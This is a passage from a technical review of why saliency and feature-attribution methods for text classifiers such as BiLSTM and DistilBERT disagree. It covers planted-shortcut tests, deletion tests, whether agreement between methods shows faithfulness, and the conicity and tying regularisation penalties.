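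Redundant evidence could lower agreement even without flatness at the text itself. Two words that each suffice for a prediction have a negative interaction, and methods differ in how they divide interactions among words. This would fit the low agreement on easy texts. But ambiguous texts can contain interactions too, such as negations, and Jukić and colleagues did not measure interactions in either kind of text.

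### Text length and saturated probabilities

Jukić and colleagues did not control for text length, which might differ between easy and ambiguous texts. Their figures suggest that length is not the main reason agreement differs between the two groups. IMDb reviews are roughly nine times as long as SST sentences, and the task is the same, yet agreement is only 0.10 higher on IMDb for easy texts and 0.06 higher for ambiguous ones. The gap between easy and ambiguous texts within SST is 0.12. Length alone could explain this gap only if the two groups of sentences differed implausibly in length. The comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in other ways.

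*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives some reason to think that text length matters for attention and gradients. It tests whether the top 20% of tokens under each method preserve a generative language model's prediction better than random tokens do. On SST-2 sentences with a DeepSeek model, attention beat random tokens 62% of the time and the gradient only 41%, so the two methods must often have chosen different tokens. On the longer IMDb reviews, both methods beat random tokens most of the time on the more capable models. This doesn't prove that they agreed more, since a long review may contain enough telling words for both methods to succeed with different ones.

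Saturated probabilities are another possible cause. If the software explains the probability of a class instead of the raw score, the derivative of a two-class output contains the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Easy texts have p near 1, so the factor is small for them. Jukić and colleagues do not specify which output they explained.

Saturation of the probability can make Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT disagree only if words also interact in the raw score. If the raw score is a sum of separate word effects, both methods divide the change in probability in proportion to those effects. If words interact, Integrated Gradients gives most weight to the part of the path where the probability rises, which may be far from the actual text when the prediction is very confident. Repeating the comparison with raw scores would show how much this contributes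 to the disagreement.

### Words and phrases that methods favour

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) examines which kinds of words each method selects. The model was a DistilBERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kamp and colleagues explained its predictions with LIME and a variant of SHAP, as well as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the last two with and without multiplication by the input. They looked at the top four tokens for each of 9,842 test examples.

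The methods fell into two groups according to the word classes of their top tokens. For gradient times input and both versions of Integrated Gradients, about 10% of the top tokens were punctuation marks. The gradient, LIME and SHAP selected a mix of word classes closer to that of human annotators. Of 36 statistical comparisons between the groups, 25 showed a significant difference, while none within a group did. Methods that selected similar word classes also tended to agree with each other and with people, except that the methods in the first group agreed poorly even among themselves.

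Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", in which both the gradient and gradient times input had selected at least one word. The gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them. In 899 of those, gradient times input selected the determiner. Each method usually selected only one of the two words, so they often selected the same phrase but different tokens.

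Kamp and colleagues concluded that methods agree more on syntactic spans, the short phrases that a parser identifies, than on tokens. Their agreement score was 0.69 for spans and 0.61 for tokens. The score gives 1 to a token that both methods select and 0.5 to a token that only one selects, then averages over all selected tokens. The number of top tokens varied between texts, following a rule from *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023). Under this rule, a token is important if its score is above the average for the text and higher than the scores of both its neighbours.

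Most of that rise is probably due to chance, because there are fewer spans than tokens and random selections of spans therefore overlap more. When Kamp and colleagues compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, the average agreement was about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. Agreement between the methods exceeded this baseline by about 0.03 at both levels. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell below their shuffled baselines in some comparisons. There is good evidence that the methods prefer different words on this one classifier, but weak evidence that they agree on phrases.

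These preferences can change with the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences with random labels, so that no position or word could predict the class. They measured how far the distribution of each method's top token was from uniform, on a scale from 0 to 1. In sequences made of "table", "the" and full stops, the gradient's word preference was 0.04 on BERT and 0.30 on ModernBERT. In sequences of full stops and commas, the gradient's position preference was 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients.

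Models rarely learn nothing useful, but the experiment shows that methods can favour different tokens even when the text contains no real evidence. The same study also trained classifiers to detect statements about causes, which they did almost perfectly. In texts without such a statement, the methods selected more punctuation and function words, apparently because no word marks the absence of a cause. Methods may therefore disagree more on a class defined by something missing, although the study did not measure agreement on individual texts.

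### Model size, fine-tuning and tokenisation

Most research on these factors measures how faithful or plausible each method is, not how well the methods agree. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (2024) comes closest to measuring agreement. Using 100 texts per dataset, it found larger gaps in quality between methods on the generative model Vicuna than on RoBERTa. Large gaps suggest the methods gave different explanations, but small gaps wouldn't show that they agreed, because two methods can be equally faithful on average while choosing different tokens.

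Studies disagree about the effect of model size. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) found explanations less faithful on a large BERT than on the base version. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) compared four sizes of DeBERTaV3 and found that LIME's explanations did not become more plausible as the models grew and performed better. Because it used only LIME, the study can't show whether methods agree less on larger models. In work on fine-tuning by Zhou and others, cited by Kamp and colleagues, more training data usually made explanations more plausible but not more faithful.

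Tokenisation could affect agreement directly. If a tokeniser splits "unloading" into "un" and "loading", two methods can select different pieces of the word and appear to disagree. In an example from Kamp and colleagues, methods highlighted different pieces of this word.

Zhao and Aletras tested how tokenisation affects faithfulness by replacing the tokeniser of XLM-R, a multilingual model, with that of a French RoBERTa. They scored how well the tokens ranked highest by attention preserve the prediction, with 1 being the level of random rankings. On French texts, the score rose from 1.08 to 1.23, compared with 1.29 for the French model. But the differences between multilingual and monolingual models mostly vanished in a softer test that alters every token in proportion to its importance score.

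Basu and Chakraborty found no simple relation between tokenisation and faithfulness. GPT-2's tokeniser splits Hindi into much smaller pieces than French, yet attention beat random tokens 65% of the time in Hindi and only 16% in French. Neither study measured agreement. A more direct test would be to add up the scores of each word's pieces and then compare the methods again. If agreement rose more than chance agreement did, tokenisation would account for part of the disagreement.

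## Whether agreement shows that an explanation is faithful

Many researchers measure agreement because they take it as a sign of faithfulness. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and trace it to Jain and Wallace. They also cite Mohankumar and others (2020), who found that a training penalty raised the correlation between attention weights and Integrated Gradients and presented the increase as evidence that attention had become more faithful.

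### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For each prediction, a trained model has exactly one true ranking of the tokens by importance.
2. A faithful method recovers that ranking.
3. Therefore faithful methods agree, and when two methods disagree, at least one of them is unfaithful.

Jukić and colleagues state the first premise explicitly, writing that a trained model "can only have a single feature importance ranking for its decision". They assume the second premise and conclude that when methods disagree, at least one of them, and perhaps all, are unfaithful.

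Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should correlate with gradients and leave-one-out scores, because it is clear what those measures mean. They said that how strong the correlation must be is subjective. They also acknowledged that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, in which case they would want all of them highlighted.

Jain and Wallace's case against attention rested on more than agreement. In one negative film review, the classifier gave a high attention weight to "waste". They kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. One set emphasised "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. They concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

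The argument is that disagreement implies unfaithfulness. This does not justify inferring faithfulness from agreement, which is the inference Mohankumar and others needed.

Two explanations can disagree substantially and still both be fairly faithful. Suppose that true scores exist, and that two explanations each have a Pearson correlation of v with them. The correlation between the two explanations is then at least 2v² − 1. For example, if both correlate at 0.9 with the true scores, they must correlate at 0.62 or more with each other. If two explanations have a correlation of r, the less faithful one can't correlate with the true scores at more than √((1 + r)/2). For r = 0.30, a typical value for DistilBERT, that limit is 0.81, which many users would find acceptable. A high r sets no lower limit on faithfulness, since two identical explanations can both be unrelated to the true scores.

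### One model, several correct rankings

Neely and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so many "equally faithful compressions" of the same model may exist. For example, there are 1,024 ways to choose which tokens to delete from a ten-token text, and an explanation reduces the classifier's scores for all of them to ten numbers. Every method has to discard some of this information, and methods differ in what they discard.

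A model computes one function, but it can have more than one faithful explanation because the function doesn't determine what "important" means. For example, leave-one-out and the Shapley value can rank the words of "superb, wonderful cast" differently without either being wrong. Jukić and colleagues hold instead that a single model should have a single faithful explanation. They accept that people may find many explanations of a prediction adequate, but they say this concerns only plausibility.

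The first premise becomes true once someone chooses a definition, such as the Shapley value with padding tokens in place of absent words. Disagreement between two methods meant to estimate the same quantity then reveals an error. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, barely agreed on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two methods are not interchangeable, but the result seems to justify the stronger conclusion that at least one of the approximations was poor, unless the baselines differed.

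Neely and colleagues also treat the low agreement on DistilBERT as evidence against the argument's assumptions, because accepting evaluation by agreement would mean concluding that at most one of their methods came near the ideal. But that conclusion could be right. Agreement would be low if most of the methods were unfaithful or if they were faithful under different definitions, and only a test with a known answer can distinguish these cases.

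### Methods that agree and are wrong together

Related methods can share a fault. Schlegel and Hänsch repeat a warning from Krishna and colleagues that explanations in high agreement "can still be jointly wrong". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) gives a clear example on text. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on words they had planted. On BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline found the planted words equally often, to two decimal places, in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. In film-review sentences where one planted word determined the class, each method ranked that word first only 29% of the time.

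Bastings and colleagues infer from the equal success rates that averaging gradients along the path made no difference, although equal rates don't prove that the explanations were identical. They don't explain the failure, but one possible cause is that BERT standardises each embedding before using it, subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their spread. If the software computed the scores just before that step, shrinking an embedding towards zero would hardly change the output. Both methods measure the effect of that shrinking, so they would have almost nothing to measure.

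*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar result for features inside a language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden representations as a long list of mostly inactive features. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave the same result for a linear classifier built on 116 of these features. When the features were changed directly, the effects had a correlation with the scores of 0.26 for importance but −0.05 for direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The classifier's own weights reached 0.41 for direction. By this test, the three methods agreed but gave no usable information about the direction of a feature's effect.

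### Agreement as one piece of evidence

Jukić and colleagues argue that every way of testing faithfulness has drawbacks, so researchers should combine several. They argue that agreement adds credibility to the other tests, but don't claim that it is enough on its own. They also admit that evaluation by agreement assumes most saliency methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence that their explanations are faithful when the methods make independent errors. In that case, the correlation between two explanations is the product of their correlations with the truth, so two explanations that correlate at 0.64 could each correlate with the truth at 0.8. If the methods share errors, their explanations could correlate at 0.64 even if neither correlates with the truth. Agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients is therefore better evidence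 than agreement between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, which both rely on gradients.

The assumption that most methods are near the truth matters most when one method disagrees with the rest. If gradient times input, zero-baseline Integrated Gradients and the length of the gradient had been compared on BERT, the length of the gradient would probably have looked like the outlier, even though it ranked the planted word first in 99% of the sentences.

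Neely and colleagues recommended in 2022 that, instead of measuring agreement, people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task, possibly alongside diagnostic tests. The intuition check measures plausibility, so it would count against a method that correctly revealed a classifier's reliance on an absurd cue.

### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from its training data and that fails on slightly different data, such as "reviews containing '3 out of 10' are negative". Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts so that they would know which tokens mattered. They used three kinds:

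- a single invented token that determines the class
- an invented token that determines the class only if another special token is also present
- a pair of invented tokens whose order determines the class

They inserted the tokens at random positions in copies of real texts, gave each copy the label that the shortcut required, and added the copies to the training data, increasing its size by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative by itself.

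Two checks showed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. The LSTM and BERT classifiers averaged more than 99.9% accuracy on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so no other words could have revealed the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The table gives each method's precision on film-review sentences from SST-2. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one or two tokens depending on the size of the shortcut. Random rankings would score roughly 0.05 for one token and 0.1 for two.

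| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
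| Integrated Gradients, filler-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The best method depends on the classifier. The gradient's length is nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only about half of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. LIME is the most consistent on these sentences, though its precision fell to 0.59 for one two-token shortcut in Wikipedia comments.

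These results weaken the reply that disagreeing methods are faithful to different definitions of importance. If one token alone fixes the class, it should rank first under almost any reasonable definition. An exception would be a sentence whose other words already favoured that class, since removing the planted token might then change little. But Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results. At least some of the disagreement on BERT is therefore error, and the same may be true of DistilBERT.

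Precision can miss differences further down the ranking. For the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, the LSTM's gradients had a precision of 0.56 when tokens were ranked by gradient length and 0.60 when they were ranked by gradient mean. But to find both planted tokens, a user would have had to read 13 tokens on average in the ranking by length and 21 in the ranking by mean.

As Jukić and colleagues point out, planted shortcuts show the true importance of only a few inserted tokens, so a method could pass the test and still rank every other word badly. The shortcuts are also unusually strong. When one token decides the prediction, an unsigned score such as the gradient's length isn't hurt by its lack of a sign, but in an ordinary mixed review it can't separate praise from criticism. Bastings and colleagues ran each configuration once, on English texts with two classes.

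Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, designed a less extreme test. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name occurred only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. Swapping in the "bad" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and swapping in the "good" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

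This design lets researchers set how much a cue matters and measure the result, but it doesn't provide a neutral ground truth for each review. Replacing a name and recording the change is a form of leave-one-out, so the test may favour similar methods. Eshuijs and colleagues also used their data to develop a new method that traces the output of particular attention heads back to the tokens, so independent tests of it would be more convincing.

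### Diagnostic properties

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, scored methods on five properties. They used a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on three tasks, which involved film reviews, tweets, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other.

| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Agreement with people | How highly the method ranks the words that annotators marked |
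| Confidence indication | How well the scores predict the model's confidence |
| Faithfulness | How fast performance falls as the highest-scoring words disappear |
| Rationale consistency | Whether two models with similar internal activations on a text get similar explanations |
| Dataset consistency | Whether two texts with similar activations in one model get similar explanations |

Gradient methods that use the length of the vector scored higher on average over all five properties. On BERT, the gradient's length averaged between 0.69 and 0.78 on the three tasks, compared with 0.31 to 0.43 for the mean of gradient times input. This matches the planted-shortcut results for BERT, and the two tests are different enough for the match to count as support.

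The two tests give conflicting results for gradient times input on the LSTM. One study averaged the entries and the other summed them, but both rank the tokens the same way. Gradient times input was among the weakest methods in the diagnostic study, scoring 0.43 to 0.48, but in the other study it found 76% to 100% of the tokens planted in SST-2 sentences. The studies used different networks and datasets, and their scores measure different things.

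The averages are hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness because they include agreement with people, which measures plausibility. Atanasova and colleagues found that high faithfulness and high agreement with people don't necessarily occur together. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.52, higher than leave-one-out at 0.32 or sampled Shapley values at 0.48. It is therefore better to look at the properties separately.

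Some properties also favour certain methods by design. LIME, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values best indicated the model's confidence. Atanasova and colleagues expected this because these methods calculate their scores from changes in confidence. The consistency measures rely on the assumption that similar activations mean similar reasoning, and averaging activations over a whole network may hide important differences.

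### Deletion tests

The faithfulness property is an example of a deletion test. Atanasova and colleagues masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the model's performance P each time. The result is the area under the curve of

P(no tokens masked) − P(i% of tokens masked)

A larger area means performance fell sooner, so the method had ranked influential words near the top. Using the whole range avoids having to choose an arbitrary number of words to remove.

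The number of words a deletion test removes can reverse its result. In "superb, wonderful cast", leave-one-out removes "cast" first, which lowers the classifier's score by 0.1. Integrated Gradients removes one of the adjectives first, which doesn't change the score. After two deletions, the score has still fallen by only 0.1 with the leave-one-out ranking, but by 1 with the Integrated Gradients ranking. Leave-one-out therefore does better if the test stops after one word, and Integrated Gradients does better if it stops after two or uses the whole curve. A deletion test, like a saliency method, has its own definition of importance.

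As with deletion methods, performance may fall only because the masked texts are strange. Conversely, Atanasova and colleagues cite findings that models can stay confident when only a few apparently meaningless words remain. It helps to compare each method with random deletions, as the ICE test by Basu and Chakraborty does, because random deletions also damage the text. However, this corrects only for the average damage, and removing a verb may make a sentence stranger than removing an article.

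Another approach is to remove the top-ranked words from the training texts and retrain the model, so that it has been trained on texts with missing words before it is tested on them. Neely and colleagues cite a study by Hooker and others in which gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings on this test. But the retrained model can learn to use redundant words that the original ignored, so the test partly measures a different model. Jukić and colleagues note that a recursive version by Madsen and others reduces the original test's problems, but requires many rounds of training that take a lot of compute.

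### What a remedy for disagreement has to show

A procedure can raise agreement without making any explanation more faithful. If we replaced every method's scores with the number of letters in each word, the methods would agree perfectly, but the scores would be worthless as explanations because they wouldn't depend on the classifier. A successful remedy should therefore raise agreement without worsening results on independent tests of faithfulness.

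A remedy that combines or selects explanations leaves the model unchanged, so researchers can run these tests directly on the old and new explanations. A remedy that changes training produces a different model, which should classify about as accurately as the old one, since a very simple model may be easy to explain but of little use. Researchers also need a random baseline for each model's deletion results, because the performance of a model that has become less sensitive to missing words will fall less even if its explanations are just as good.

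Planted shortcuts are especially useful here. Researchers can add the same shortcut to the training data of both models, confirm that both rely on it, and compare how often each method finds it. If the methods agree more after the change but find the planted words less often, they have converged on a wrong answer. Researchers have also used features known to be irrelevant to check models trained directly for agreement.

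## Regularising hidden representations to raise agreement

Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss to favour models with some property besides accuracy. Jukić and colleagues used it to test whether entangled hidden representations make saliency methods disagree. They trained some classifiers normally and others with one of two penalties on entanglement, then compared how well the methods agreed on each. Both penalties come from earlier work that tried to make attention weights faithful explanations.

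### Conicity

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, penalised conicity, the measure of entanglement described earlier. For T tokens with representations h₁ to h_T and mean h̄,

conicity(H) = (1/T) · Σ cos(hₜ, h̄)

If two tokens have the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5). Each vector is at 45 degrees to the mean, so conicity is 0.71.

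Mohankumar and colleagues found average conicities between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs with attention across 14 datasets. Randomly oriented vectors would have averaged between 0.02 and 0.30. The penalty lowered conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24, including a drop from 0.68 to 0.20 on film-review sentences from SST.

Low conicity shows that the representations point in different directions, but not that each one describes its own token. If the network swapped the representations of two tokens, conicity would stay the same.

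### Tying

The penalty of Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, does depend on which token a representation belongs to. Called tying, it is the average squared distance between each hidden representation and the embedding eₜ of its token:

tying(H, E) = (1/T) · Σ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

The two penalties can rank the same networks differently. Suppose a text has two tokens with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1):

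| Hidden representations | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the embeddings: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Swapped: (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.71 | 2 |
| Identical: (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

The distance between hidden representations and embeddings is defined only if both have the same number of dimensions. Tutek and Šnajder therefore gave their BiLSTM 150 dimensions for each reading direction, for a total of 300, to match their 300-dimensional embeddings.

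They reasoned that training rewards only the correct class, so it doesn't encourage a classifier to preserve information about individual words. They passed each hidden representation through the decoder on its own to see what it contained. In one SST sentence, most tokens in the ordinary model, including neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. With tying, the neutral words stayed close to the decision boundary.

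Attention weights also mattered more in the tied model. Shuffling them among the tokens of SST sentences lowered F1 (a score that balances precision and recall) by 18 points, compared with 5 without tying. On full film reviews, F1 fell by 43 points, compared with 13. When the tied model used a three-layer LSTM, F1 on full reviews fell by only 21 points. Tutek and Šnajder regard the multilayer results as preliminary, but these results are a reason to be cautious about deeper networks such as DistilBERT.

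### The effect on agreement

Jukić and colleagues used one penalty at a time. For a text with the correct label y (0 or 1) and predicted probability p of class 1, the full training loss is

loss = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ · penalty

The first part of the loss is the usual binary cross-entropy, the penalty is either conicity or tying, and λ sets the penalty's strength. They used the same two architectures, four datasets, four saliency methods and five seeds as in their measurements on ordinary models. Every dataset had two classes, because they reduced TREC to its two most frequent question types.

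The table gives the average agreement over all six pairs of methods.

| Model | Dataset | r, ordinary | r, conicity | r, tying | tau, ordinary | tau, conicity | tau, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| BiLSTM | SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| BiLSTM | TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| BiLSTM | IMDb | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
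| DistilBERT | SUBJ | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| DistilBERT | SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| DistilBERT | TREC | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Tying raised agreement in every row on both measures. On DistilBERT, Pearson's r rose from 0.28 to 0.60 on SST and from 0.36 to 0.51 on IMDb. The improvement on IMDb looks smaller by Kendall's tau, which rose from 0.18 to 0.24, meaning that two methods ordered about 62% of token pairs the same way, up from 59%.

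Jukić and colleagues conclude that regularisation "consistently and significantly" improves agreement across all models and datasets. This is true of tying but not of conicity, which raised ten of the 16 averages, lowered five and left one unchanged. Conicity had almost no effect on DistilBERT for SST and TREC. On the BiLSTM, it lowered r but raised tau for IMDb, and raised r but lowered tau for SUBJ.

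The weak results on DistilBERT may be due to a weak penalty. Jukić and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 10 for conicity and from 0.1 to 20 for tying, and meant to keep the largest value that lowered validation F1 by no more than three points. For conicity on SST and TREC, they chose 0.1. If they followed their rule, 0.3 lowered F1 by more than three points on SST, so the conicity penalty there was either too weak to raise agreement or lowered F1 too much.

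Two of the six pairs again complicate the averages because they compare related methods, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP. The published results for the penalised models don't report these pairs separately, but because no correlation can exceed 1, the overall average sets a minimum for the average of the other four. On the BiLSTM with conicity, the unrelated pairs must have averaged at least 0.97 on TREC, up from 0.32. On DistilBERT with tying, they must have averaged at least 0.40 on SST, up from 0.20. For IMDb, the minimum is 0.27, the same as the average without tying, so the whole gain there could have come from the related pairs, though that seems unlikely.

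With DistilBERT, tying was significantly better than both alternatives on all four datasets in one-sided Wilcoxon tests corrected for multiple comparisons. With five training runs, such a test cannot produce a p-value below 0.031, which is not significant after correcting for two tests. The tests must therefore have compared something more numerous than training runs, perhaps individual texts. If so, they are weaker evidence about how the gain would vary with new random seeds.

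### Gains on easy, ambiguous and hard texts

Jukić and colleagues also compared ordinary and tied models on texts of different difficulty. The table gives Pearson's r before and after tying, almost certainly for DistilBERT.

| Dataset | Easy | Ambiguous | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.28 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.57 |
| SST | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.63 | 0.30 → 0.55 |
| TREC | 0.33 → 0.49 | 0.50 → 0.62 | 0.32 → 0.40 |
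| IMDb | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.59 | 0.36 → 0.51 |

The average gain was about 0.2 for easy and ambiguous texts and 0.16 for hard ones. Tying therefore helped in every group.

Tying also made DistilBERT less confident and its predictions more variable from epoch to epoch. Ambiguous texts had higher agreement to begin with, so tying might have raised the average partly by making more texts ambiguous. That can't explain the whole increase, because agreement on ambiguous texts in the ordinary models averaged only 0.44 over the four datasets, while agreement on all texts in the tied models averaged 0.55.

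### The cost in accuracy

The next table gives F1 on the test data, with the chosen λ in brackets.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | SUBJ | 0.92 | 0.90 (1) | 0.89 (1) |
| BiLSTM | SST | 0.78 | 0.76 (1) | 0.78 (0.5) |
| BiLSTM | TREC | 0.89 | 0.86 (1) | 0.89 (1) |
| BiLSTM | IMDb | 0.89 | 0.88 (0.3) | 0.86 (1) |
| DistilBERT | SUBJ | 0.93 | 0.90 (5) | 0.93 (1) |
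| DistilBERT | SST | 0.83 | 0.83 (0.1) | 0.82 (0.5) |
| DistilBERT | TREC | 0.92 | 0.92 (0.1) | 0.91 (0.3) |
| DistilBERT | IMDb | 0.86 | 0.86 (1) | 0.88 (1) |

Neither penalty lowered the test score by more than three points, and tying lowered it by at most one point on DistilBERT. The drops were small partly because the selection rule was meant to exclude models with larger ones.

The published validation scores don't fully match that rule. With conicity, DistilBERT's validation F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on both SUBJ and TREC, and the BiLSTM's fell from 0.91 to 0.87 on TREC. For DistilBERT on TREC, perhaps no λ satisfied the rule and Jukić and colleagues used the smallest. That can't explain the drop on SUBJ, where they chose a λ of 5 although weaker penalties were available. Conicity's largest gain in agreement for DistilBERT was also on SUBJ, so it came with an unusually large drop in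 validation F1.

The agreement and F1 scores may also come from different versions of a model. Jukić and colleagues measured agreement after the last epoch but took test F1 from the epoch with the best validation score. If a model was less accurate by the last epoch, the F1 table understates the accuracy lost in raising agreement. Measuring both at the same epoch would avoid the problem.

### No test of faithfulness

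Jukić and colleagues did not run a deletion test or plant a shortcut, so their results don't show that any saliency method became more faithful.

They also left out LIME. All four of their methods compare the text with a baseline and use the network's internals. Higher agreement among these four doesn't show that they also agree better with methods like LIME, which only delete words and observe the output. A sample of texts like the one Neely and colleagues used would have been enough to check this.

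In the original work on conicity, Mohankumar and colleagues also tested attention weights by a measure other than agreement. They erased hidden representations in order of attention weight until the prediction changed. In several datasets, they had to erase a much smaller share in the penalised LSTMs than in ordinary ones. This suggests that attention became a better guide to which representations matter, but it provides little evidence about whether DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients became a better guide to which words matter.

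*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), a study of image classifiers, includes the kind of evidence that was missing. It tested a penalty designed to keep explanations stable when an image is flipped or otherwise transformed, and it reports insertion and deletion scores as well as stability. Insertion adds the highest-ranked parts of an image first, so a higher score is better; deletion removes them first, so a lower score is better. On one image Transformer, insertion rose from 0.45 to 0.68 and deletion fell from 0.14 to 0.05. These scores still need to be compared with a random baseline for each model.

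### Is entanglement the cause, or is the new model just simpler?

Jukić and colleagues argue that if the same penalties improve both attention and the agreement between saliency methods, entanglement probably causes both problems. Their experiment shows that changing a model's training can greatly increase agreement, but it is much weaker evidence about why agreement increases.

Without conicity values for their models, we can't tell whether agreement rose most where entanglement fell most. They could have checked this using the models they had already trained with many values of λ. They also didn't try an unrelated penalty, such as stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. If that raised agreement as much as tying did, there would be little reason to single out entanglement as the cause.

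In the work on attention, lower entanglement didn't always bring higher agreement. With the conicity penalty, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose on 13 of the 14 datasets. But on SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51, even though conicity dropped from 0.56 to 0.12. The correlation between attention weights and Integrated Gradients also fell on SNLI, from 0.38 to 0.26. These figures compare attention with saliency methods, not saliency methods with one another, but a general account of entanglement should explain them.

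The penalties may instead raise agreement by weakening interactions between words. If tying were perfect, each hidden representation would equal its token's embedding, and words could affect one another only through the attention weights or later steps. Such a model would have fewer interactions for saliency methods to treat differently.

The earlier formula f = 2a + 3bc, for the text "enjoyable, not bad", shows what could go wrong. Suppose regularisation forced the model to treat each word separately, and it learned the best additive approximation:

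f = 2a + 1.5b + 1.5c − 0.75

Leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value now all give (2, 1.5, 1.5), and all three are faithful to the new model. But they agree because the model can no longer handle negation. It adds 1.5 points for "bad" whether or not "not" is present, so "enjoyable, bad" scores higher than "enjoyable" alone.

F1 on film reviews might not reveal such a loss. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a network that processes each word without its context. It classified 80.1% of SST sentences correctly, compared with 80.0% for the LSTM with the conicity penalty and 81.8% for the ordinary LSTM. On IMDb the three were within about one percentage point of one another. A classifier can therefore ignore most of the context on these datasets and still score nearly as well. On questions about CNN news articles, however, the penalised LSTM scored 58% and the context-free network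 37%, so the conicity penalty doesn't stop a model from using context when the task requires it.

Tutek and Šnajder provide indirect evidence that tying does more than preserve information about each word. They also tested a variant that adds each token's embedding to its hidden representation. For frequent words in SST, this raised the estimated mutual information between embedding and hidden representation from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly more than the 4.9 achieved by tying. But when they passed each token through the decoder separately, the average probability for the predicted class barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.69, whereas tying lowered it to 0.59. The variant's hidden representations still encoded the prediction for the whole sentence as well as their own word. Tying seems to remove some of this sentence-level information, which fits a model with weaker interactions.

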